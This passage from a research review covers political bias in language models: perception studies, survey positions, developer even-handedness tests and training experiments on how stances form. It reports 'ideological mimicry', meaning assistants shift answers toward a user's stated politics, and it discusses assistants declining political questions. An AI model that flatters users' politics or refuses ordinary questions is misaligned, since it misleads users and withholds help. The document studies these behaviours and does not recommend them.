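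Perceived slant and a model's position on a survey scale are different measures, and they can disagree. People rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning among the eight companies, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's Grok models to be the most conservative on average. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok. Hall also acknowledges that an answer can be factually correct without seeming neutral, or seem neutral without being factually correct. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the three researchers say they aimed to assess how users perceive the models in practice, not what the companies intended.

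### Answers that follow the user's politics

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question the assumption behind the dispute so far, that each model has one position which a good enough test would find. They tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten disputed topics in the US, the UK and Australia, scoring every stance on a five-point scale. They were looking for "ideological mimicry", a shift in a model's stance towards the politics that the user's message conveys.

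One experiment added a short biography of the user before an otherwise unchanged survey question. All eight models in this analysis gave more liberal answers to users described as liberal and more conservative answers to users described as conservative. The gap between the two was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6, which had the largest gap. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, so the models adapted to the user's stated politics but hardly at all to stereotypes about which groups hold which views. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, so we don't know whether free-text answers would shift as much.

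The researchers also swapped politically loaded terms in the questions, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Among the seven open models, the two wordings produced answers on opposite sides of the issue in 24.0% of the multiple-choice pairs, compared with 9.8% of the free-text pairs. For the three closed models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%.

Changing the premise of the question had a larger average effect than changing its terms (1.14 points against 0.74). One version of an immigration question might emphasize pressure on public services and the other economic growth. This result is harder to interpret because a model can agree both that immigration strains services and that it helps the economy without contradicting itself, yet the multiple-choice scoring would record a shift from one side to the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe the result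 as a difference in agreement and not purely as a change in policy stance.

A model that tracks moral reasons could respond to pressure on public services, because that pressure is relevant to immigration policy. The user's politics are not relevant, so a model that changes its answer because the user is a conservative is responding to something other than the merits. A plausible explanation is that it tends to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The selection hypothesis would predict sycophancy if raters preferred answers that matched their own politics. But the study did not compare base and instruct models, so it cannot show that preference training is the cause. A base model might do something similar, having learned from ordinary text that people often talk to those who agree with them.

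Aldahoul and colleagues describe a family of response patterns that depend on the role and instructions a model receives, rather than attributing a single ideology to it. On this view, "the model opposes the death penalty" means that it tends to oppose the death penalty when a user of unknown politics asks in neutral terms. That default is still worth knowing, since training shapes it and many users will encounter it. A complete description would also include how far the answer moves when the user's politics are known, because two models with the same default can behave very differently if one keeps its answer and the other changes it to match each user's politics.

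The effect should not be exaggerated, since a gap of 0.61 points between the answers given to liberal and conservative users can leave both answers on the same side of the scale. People's survey answers also change with the wording, although Röttger and colleagues consider the models they tested much less stable than people.

### How developers measure and train for even-handedness

Developers have responded with published rules and free-text tests. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". The defaults in its *Introducing the Model Spec* include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, a later version also includes a rule that the model should present perspectives from any point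 of an opinion spectrum.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar aims. Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually provide it in a form the viewpoint's supporters would recognise. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

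To test its own models, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the US border, the neutral version asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version claims that the country is being invaded. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that a version of GPT-5 then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

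- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Wordings and premises that favoured the same side as liberal biographies moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while those that favoured the other side moved them 0.23 points. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence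 of how the model handles them.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as two requests for a persuasive essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without standing instructions.

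A model could score high on this test by writing equally good essays for both sides and still favour one of them when someone asks which is right. Results also depend heavily on what the grader looks for. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* graded the tone of answers to paired requests, and newer GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models scored far lower. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or consensus on how to measure it.

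Both companies use a model as the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. High agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but two models can share an error. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a grader mistook neutral answers for left-leaning ones, training against its scores could push neutral answers to the right. But labelling articles is a different task from applying a detailed rubric, so it is unclear whether the companies' graders have this problem.

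Developers also train models to be even-handed. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude should discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration without taking sides. OpenAI has also sought approval from outside the company, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society organizations across the political spectrum.

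### Does a balanced answer express an opinion?

A model that gives both sides still leaves something to explain, because it can only be balanced on some questions and somebody has to decide which. Few people want the arguments for and against slavery presented as equals. Anthropic's criterion is a lack of empirical or moral consensus, which doesn't settle whose consensus counts or how much dissent is enough to break it. People who regard abortion as the killing of a child and people who regard it as a basic right may both deny that it has two reasonable sides, in which case a model that presents it that way disagrees with both groups.

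A model can also treat a question as uncontested without anyone noticing. The model that recommended culling wild horses without mentioning the animals' interests answered as if there were no debate about animal ethics in which to take a side. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes the related complaint that it is "naive or disingenuous" of OpenAI to imply that important context can be separated from controversy. Even a balanced answer involves choosing which facts to include and which arguments to put first.

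Hall says in Harrison's article that models that tend towards neutral answers may inadvertently reinforce the status quo. An answer that calls the death penalty an unsettled question, for example, gives nobody a reason to change the law, whether the law allows the penalty or forbids it. Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and advises companies to decide which values are non-negotiable for them. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that, for lack of better tools, technology executives are in effect left to decide the ideological direction of their models.

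A teacher or a civil servant may have good reasons to keep political opinions out of their work, and a system that talks to millions of people may have stronger ones. But withholding a judgment is different from weighing the arguments and finding them equal. Anthropic's trait is to withhold judgment, on the grounds that it isn't the model's place to offer opinions on such subjects. Answers produced by such a rule don't show how strong the arguments on each side are.

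The selection hypothesis therefore applies to balanced answers as much as to partisan ones. People in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated neutral answers as better and were more likely to trust them, and developers reward such answers directly. If several assistants all call abortion a complex issue with many perspectives, it may be because people approve of that form of answer. Changing the facts of a case would test this too. A model that responds to reasons should at least indicate that the balance of arguments has shifted, while one that has only learned the form will list the same arguments for and against.

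### What survives the objection

The question format alone cannot explain the difference between base and instruct models. The base versions of Qwen, Falcon and Llama answered the same CES questions, with the same two options, and mostly landed near the centre, while the instruct versions landed near the strong Democrats. The format may have contributed in combination with the training, since a model trained to avoid taking sides must still choose an answer when the test requires one. But if that choice were arbitrary, one would expect some of the model families to move right, and all three moved left.

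The role-play in those prompts does not explain the lean either. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their questions with other wordings and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.7 on average, whether they rephrased the instruction or dropped the request to pretend to be a voter. When they asked the models to answer as a language model, several mostly declined, but for those that still answered most questions, kappa was above 0.6. These figures cover the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half the questions under every wording. This level of agreement is evidence of a real tendency, with many exceptions on individual questions.

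In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' data, the seven open models' multiple-choice and free-text scores fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases, with a correlation of 0.58. Forced-choice answers therefore give some indication of what a model will write in free text, but not a reliable one. They support claims about the general direction of a model's default answers much better than claims about its exact position, such as whether it is closer to strong or weak Democrats, or about its view on any single policy.

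## What causes the shift: the pretraining text, the example answers or the raters?

Pretraining ends before a base model becomes an assistant, so the pretraining text can only influence how the model responds to later training. The shift itself has to come from post-training, either from the example answers the model imitates or from the raters' comparisons. Outsiders can rarely observe these stages at a large company, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who train small open models and change one part of the training at a time.

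### What pretraining passes on

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with the associations that model learned from its pretraining text. Christian and colleagues tested whether the contrast they reported between "Love" and "Freedom" was specific to one question. They had ten leading open reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma, score every word or word piece in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half for the worst.

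To interpret the scores, they used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the scores depend on what the words mean in context and not just on how common they are. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words than agency words (3.67 against 2.33 on average). The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

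Results from a second word list, which covers five areas of morality, were less clear. When prompts asked for something positive, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may concern the words themselves rather than a moral judgment. Neither model family matches a political side, because each favors some values that psychologists usually associate with liberals (care and fairness) and some that they associate more with conservatives (authority, loyalty and sanctity).

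The split between agency and communion exists before any post-training. The base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already give different probabilities to the two kinds of word, in the same pattern as the reward models. Christian and colleagues also found the split by rearranging the formula for the best possible solution in preference training. If π₀ is the starting model and π the finished one, the reward that leads from one to the other is

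r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

This calculation works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The researchers weighted the result to discount words that neither model would produce. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score in the whole vocabulary and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruct models from the two families, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

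More preference data reduces this difference but may not remove it. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to close the gap between the two families, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another team's two reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved the gap.

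Pretraining can therefore affect a finished assistant in two ways. A pretrained model provides each answer's starting probability, and if the developer also built the reward model on a pretrained model, pretraining partly determines the answer's score. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces the first influence and gives the second more weight.

This evidence concerns single words, though, and a model that ranks "freedom" above "love" could take either side on gun control or abortion. Inheritance can explain why model families differ, but not why Qwen, Falcon and Llama all moved towards the strong Democrats.

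### What the example answers teach

Bhatia and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which stances change. They trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion), saved copies at regular intervals, and asked every copy their 550 questions. GPT-4o labeled the stance of each answer and gave a probability for each of the three possible stances, so a model's average profile on immigration might be 0.30 support, 0.60 neutral and 0.10 oppose. As a check, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of cases.

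Their main measure is drift magnitude. For a stance s, such as support, on a topic T, it is the change in the average probability v between two points in training:

M(s, T) = v(s, T) after − v(s, T) before

If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.40 to 0.78, the drift magnitude for "neutral" is 0.38. The probabilities of the three stances add up to one, so a rise for one lowers the combined probability of the other two. Drift time, a second measure, is the share of training steps it takes for a stance's probability to get close to its highest or lowest level.

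They compared two widely used sets of example answers. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca supplied about 47,000, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. Both sets are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach opinions.

The example answers in WildChat and Alpaca still taught the models opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of this change came within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both assistants had the same base model, so the difference must come from the examples. The examples leaned the same way as the assistants trained on them. Among those related to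 the 11 topics, 72.3% of the WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

A "supportive" answer can lean left or right, since support for immigration is more common on the American left and support for the death penalty on the right. Alpaca leaned towards support across topics, which Bhatia and colleagues connect with earlier findings that synthetic examples tend to be overly agreeable. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were neutral because the assistant had declined to answer, and only 38% because it had given a balanced answer. A model that imitates these examples learns to avoid the question more than it learns to weigh both sides.

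Even if the shift comes from the example answers, raters may have contributed to it indirectly. OpenAI's models wrote most of these answers, after OpenAI had trained them to fit raters' preferences. GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer, which Llama and Qwen picked up from WildChat, may itself have come from raters' approval. The experiment identifies the stage at which a new model acquires its stances, but approval from another company's raters may have shaped those stances earlier.

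### Why ordinary comparisons move stances less

The researchers then continued training on two standard collections of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs of answers from each. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but makes no comparison with the starting model, and only requires the preferred answer to be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on such data causes "minimal to no value drift".

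Their own figures for UltraFeedback suggest that "minimal" is too strong. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer, with the change for a neutral answer in brackets:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 (−0.05) | +0.07 (−0.13) | +0.11 (−0.10) |
| Immigration | +0.11 (−0.10) | +0.02 (−0.12) | +0.18 (−0.17) |
| Climate change action | +0.20 (−0.18) | +0.01 (−0.10) | +0.27 (−0.24) |

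Several of these changes are small, but SimPO moved more than a quarter of the probability on climate change to support. On immigration, it added more support (0.18) than the Alpaca examples had added to the smaller Llama (0.15). Standard comparisons moved stances less than the WildChat examples did, but in some cases about as much as the Alpaca examples did.

Neutral answers also became less likely in all nine cases. The comparisons do not seem to reward particular stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers support immigration, the rater's choice cannot directly reward or punish that support.

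One plausible explanation is that the raters rewarded helpfulness. UltraFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well an answer follows the instructions, and a refusal is rarely helpful. A model that had learned from WildChat to decline questions would learn to answer them, and its answers would express whatever leaning it already had. In that case, the raters would have changed the model's stance without preferring any stance. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

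### What happens when approval is reversed

Bhatia and colleagues also came close to running the test needed for the selection hypothesis, in which only the approval is reversed. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the data, marking the supporting answer as preferred in one and the opposing answer in the other. The versions differ only in these labels.

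With DPO, the models largely followed the labels. These are the results for the two smaller models after training on WildChat. Each figure is the rise in the probability of the stance that the labels favoured:

| Topic | Llama, support preferred | Llama, opposition preferred | Qwen, support preferred | Qwen, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
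| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

On abortion, Llama went from mostly neutral answers to almost complete support under one set of labels and almost complete opposition under the other. The arguments were the same both times, so they cannot explain the difference. The labels could also overcome a wide consensus. When the preferred answers opposed democracy and favoured authoritarian government, Llama's opposition on the topic of elections and politics rose by 0.37. On racism, however, marking the supportive answers as preferred did not raise Llama's support, for reasons that are unclear.

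This is the clearest evidence so far that approval alone can determine a model's conclusion. It does not show that approval determined the conclusions of commercial assistants, whose raters did not follow a rule of always preferring one side.

The starting model also affects the result. Bhatia and colleagues say DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance it rarely took before. Their example is the rise of 0.46 on immigration, which their text gives as a rise in support but their full results list as a rise in opposition. The description fits immigration but not abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90. It fits Qwen better. On all five topics in the table, the stance more common on the American left was easier to train into Qwen than the opposite one. Qwen's mostly neutral answers may have concealed a leaning, though not a consistently left-wing one, because support for religion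 was also easier to train than opposition (0.49 against 0.17).

The training method seemed to make a large difference. PPO moved Llama's support for immigration by 0.00 under one set of labels and its opposition by 0.08 under the other, while SimPO moved them by 0.15 and 0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. But DPO has a similar restraint, and the researchers used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, so it may explain part of the difference between the methods.

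PPO sometimes caused larger shifts too. When the starting model had been trained on Alpaca, labels that favoured opposition raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The paper reports these same changes for both Llama and Qwen, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which model they belong to. The paper also says that in DPO a smaller β, the weight of the penalty, keeps the model closer to its starting point. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula implies that a smaller β lets the model move further away, as in PPO.

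### Simulated raters with opposite politics

In those experiments, the labels favoured one side every time. Real groups of raters are more mixed, even when most of them share a party. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the make-up of the group is enough to make two copies of a model diverge. They gave one copy feedback from simulated raters, 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other copy feedback from a group with the reverse split.

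They built the feedback from the survey questions in OpinionQA. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight candidate answers, each of which had to give one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated raters compared the candidates. Simulated Democrats always preferred the available option that was most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one. Simulated Republicans did the same with the Republican figures. The researchers trained both copies with DPO on the resulting pairs.

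The two copies answered 160 other questions, chosen because Democrats and Republicans differed most on them. Averaged over five runs, the copies disagreed on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) and 12.1% for Mistral 7B. All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows how feedback changes an existing assistant, not how a base model first acquires its stances.

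Two copies can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with politics, because training involves chance. The researchers therefore also measured the direction of the differences. If D and R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose an option in the survey, its political margin is

m = D − R

An option chosen by 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans has a margin of 0.25. The directional gap is the average margin of the answers from the copy with mostly Democratic feedback, minus the average for the other copy. It was positive in all five runs for each of the three models. If the direction were random, the chance of five positive results out of five would be 1 in 32 for each model, which is the reported p-value of 0.031.

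The gap was consistent but small. The researchers use it to estimate how fast a model adapts, and their estimates imply a gap of only about 0.02 to 0.05 for the main form of training. Many of the changed answers must have had little to do with party or gone against the feedback, so the 41% figure overstates how partisan the copies became. With weaker training, which used a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies differed on only 3.1% of the questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

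The effect could spread to subjects that the feedback did not cover. In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole area, such as economic policy, from the training questions and tested the models on that area alone. The two Qwen copies still differed on 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt format, and kept from about two thirds to more than four fifths of their directional gap. Mistral's political direction was stable mainly on economic policy and welfare, while GPT-OSS's varied with the subject and the prompt. Some of these tests were very small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

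The results for Qwen show that training can change a model's answers on topics the training prompts did not cover. Ryan and colleagues' explanation for Starling's unchanged ranking of countries, that the prompts did not cover the topic, is therefore not a general rule. Survey answers on taxes, immigration and foreign policy tend to correlate in the US, and a model that has learned this pattern from text may extend a party's position from one subject to another. An opinion about which country has the best flag does not correlate with other opinions in this way.

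### What pooling feedback does

Törnberg and colleagues also tested a remedy, using an even smaller Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from simulated raters who represented the whole survey population. The more the two copies shared this common source, the less they differed:

| Share of pooled feedback | Questions answered differently |
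|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The directional gap fell from 0.057 to 0.009. The last row also gives a rough measure of chance. With full pooling, both copies received feedback from the same population, though not from identical simulated raters, and they still differed on 3.8% of the questions. If that is typical, chance accounts for only a small part of the original 31.9%. The main experiments did not include this comparison, and the researchers ran each pooling condition only once.

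More feedback also drove the copies further apart. The share of answers that differed between them rose from 20.6% to 32.9% as the number of simulated raters per question rose from 10 to 50. The added raters held no stronger views and answered no new questions, so repeating the same preferences was enough to widen the gap.

Pooling makes models more alike but not neutral. Törnberg and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which groups a shared target includes and how to combine their views. A pool of all Americans would give different results from a pool of all ChatGPT users, and both would leave out most of the world's people.

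A third option is to train one model to give each group the answers it likes. In an exploratory experiment with one run per model, the researchers labelled every comparison with the rater's party, so that a model could learn to answer Democrats and Republicans differently. Mistral gave the two parties different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. This is direct but limited evidence that preference training can teach a model to follow its user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues observed this behaviour in finished assistants but could not identify the cause.

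### Could feedback drive commercial models apart?

If users with different politics choose different assistants, each company may learn from a politically distinct group. Törnberg and colleagues cite a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This was true even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

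The researchers simulated what would follow if this continued, with 5,000 users and four models placed on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). After each round, a model at position z moves towards the average feedback f of its current users, while a second force pulls it back to the centre:

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η sets how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ sets the pull to the centre. If a model's users stayed the same, it would settle at z = f · η / (η + λ). With the simulation's standard values of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, that is five sixths of the way from the centre to the users' average position. But a model that moves left attracts more left-leaning users, who then move it further left. Models that started almost alike drifted apart, mostly keeping their starting order.

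This outcome depends on the simulation's assumptions. The standard version assumes users are very sensitive to political fit, near the top of the range the companion experiment makes plausible. The differences did not grow when users were less sensitive or the pull to the centre was stronger. They also largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, so that no model learned specifically from its own users.

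Today's assistants don't look like the result of such a process, since most of them lean the same way politically. Grok, the main exception, attracts more Republicans, but this doesn't show that their feedback made it more conservative. Its developer may have done that on purpose, and Republicans may have chosen it for that reason.

### Real raters from different groups

The simulated raters were far more uniform than people. If 40% of real Democrats chose one option and 35% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 real people from the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Agreement was modest even within political groups, at 0.39 for liberals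 and 0.33 for conservatives on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Conservatives rated the same answers as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from each group. The versions trained on liberals' ratings wrote answers that scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than the versions trained on conservatives' ratings, a statistically significant difference but only about five percentage points. The versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, a gap of similar size.

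The study measured how the answers came across, as judged by GPT-4o mini. It did not measure whether liberal raters make a model's political conclusions more liberal. The effects were also narrow. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity, so there is little reason to assume that it would change a model's whole political outlook.

How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than who the raters were. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model. Training on the majority verdict reduced it by 0.158, and training only on answers where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. The difference between the first two methods is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings on the same measure.

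### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

If raters' opinions passed through reward models into assistants, the reward models should resemble the same groups as the assistants do. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option for OpinionQA questions. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution of answers and compared it with those of 60 demographic groups, using essentially the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues.

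The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high in similarity, while those with strong political ideologies ranked low. This profile is closer to that of the early base models than to the liberal, well-educated profile of OpenAI's instruct models. The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, although agreement was much weaker for some characteristics, such as education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

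This result may depend on how Elle turned scores into percentages, so it may not count against the idea that reward models transmit the views of liberal raters. If a model gives all the options similar scores, the conversion produces an almost even split, which can match people better than a confident choice of the most popular answer. The reward models may therefore resemble groups whose members disagree a lot, whatever those groups believe. This would also explain why agreement depended much more on the model than on the group.

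Christian and colleagues note that other work has found a political bias in reward models but has not identified its source. A reward model with clear political preferences would affect an assistant only through the answers it compares during training. If those answers were all equally neutral, or all leaned the same way, the reward model's political preferences would not affect how it ranked them.

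### How the findings fit together

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changes a model's stances little, while Törnberg and colleagues found that the raters' politics can change up to 41% of a model's answers. The difference lies mainly in the data. Törnberg and colleagues used only survey questions, focused on those that divide the parties, and paired preferred and rejected answers that chose different options. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs differ in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposite stances, they too found large changes. Raters' politics therefore matters when they are choosing between conclusions, which they seldom do in ordinary comparisons.

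Example answers can shift a model without such a contrast, because the model learns to reproduce whatever they contain, including a stance that nobody chose deliberately. This is one possible explanation for why assistants from different companies take the same side. If developers train on answers written by earlier assistants, as the makers of Alpaca did, one company's leaning can spread to others, even if their raters have different politics. This explanation is still conjecture for the three model pairs that moved towards the strong Democrats, because their developers have not published the data that would confirm it.

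The evidence is weakest for the models that most people use. Of the two standard collections of comparisons, HH-RLHF came from a leading company, Anthropic, but it dates from 2022. Anthropic and OpenAI now train their models to be even-handed on politics. If they do this by comparing partisan answers with balanced ones, their data contain the contrast that UltraFeedback lacks, and preference training could shape their models' stances much more than it did in these experiments. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Josh Engels and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that supervised fine-tuning also has the larger role in safety. That post concerns a commercial model, but it covers safety rather than political opinion.

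Törnberg and colleagues note that companies disclose little about how they collect ordinary users' feedback and use it in later versions of their models. Without that information, outsiders also can't tell whether users are moving a company's model in any political direction, or whether the company balances their feedback before it reaches the model.

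## Why are the models' answers more uniform than people's?

Models' answers can be uniform in several ways. One model may give the same answer every time it is asked the same question. Different models may give the same answer. A model may also be hard to steer, keeping to one view even when a user asks for another. One kind of uniformity can occur without another. Two assistants could each answer consistently and still disagree, and an assistant that opposes the death penalty by default might write a good defence of it on request.

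A person who answered the same question fifty times would also repeat herself, so repetition in a model is not strange in itself. It matters more in a model because the same model answers millions of people, who would have heard a variety of views if they had asked each other.

### How training can turn a majority into near-unanimity

In the best possible solution to preference training, the odds between two answers A and B are the starting odds times a factor that depends on their scores r and on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

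π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A and B take opposite sides and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by 1.5^(1/β). If the model starts at 50/50 and β is 1, it ends at 60/40, the same split as the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

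The table shows how often the model gives answer A for two sizes of majority, always from an even start:

| β | 60% of raters prefer A | 51% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without any regularization penalty in training, even a 51% majority would make the model give the majority's answer every time.

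The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in their conclusion, that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, and that training reaches the optimal solution. Training usually stops short of that solution, so these figures describe the method's theoretical target, not what a developer will get.

It is also an assumption that the starting model gives each answer equally often, and Xiao and colleagues focus on what happens when it doesn't. If the starting model gives answer A 10% of the time, then with β = 1 and 60% of raters preferring A, the trained model gives it only 14% of the time. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the raters think of it. They call this extreme case "preference collapse", and it would occur even with a perfect reward model. A small β and a lopsided starting model are separate causes of uniformity, and lowering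 β can counteract a lopsided start because it reduces the starting model's influence.

When researchers drew pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since every additional word lowers the probability of the whole text. This gap doesn't show that the models leaned heavily to one side of any question. A model could give each of a thousand pro-immigration answers a tiny probability and still favour immigration most of the time.

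The researchers propose replacing the penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers. Applied directly, this reward made one of the models produce unnatural text, so they restricted it to answers to which the starting model already assigned a reasonably high probability. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%, compared with standard training.

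### What a reward model learns from divided raters

Amplification starts from the scores, so its effect depends on what the scores represent when raters disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

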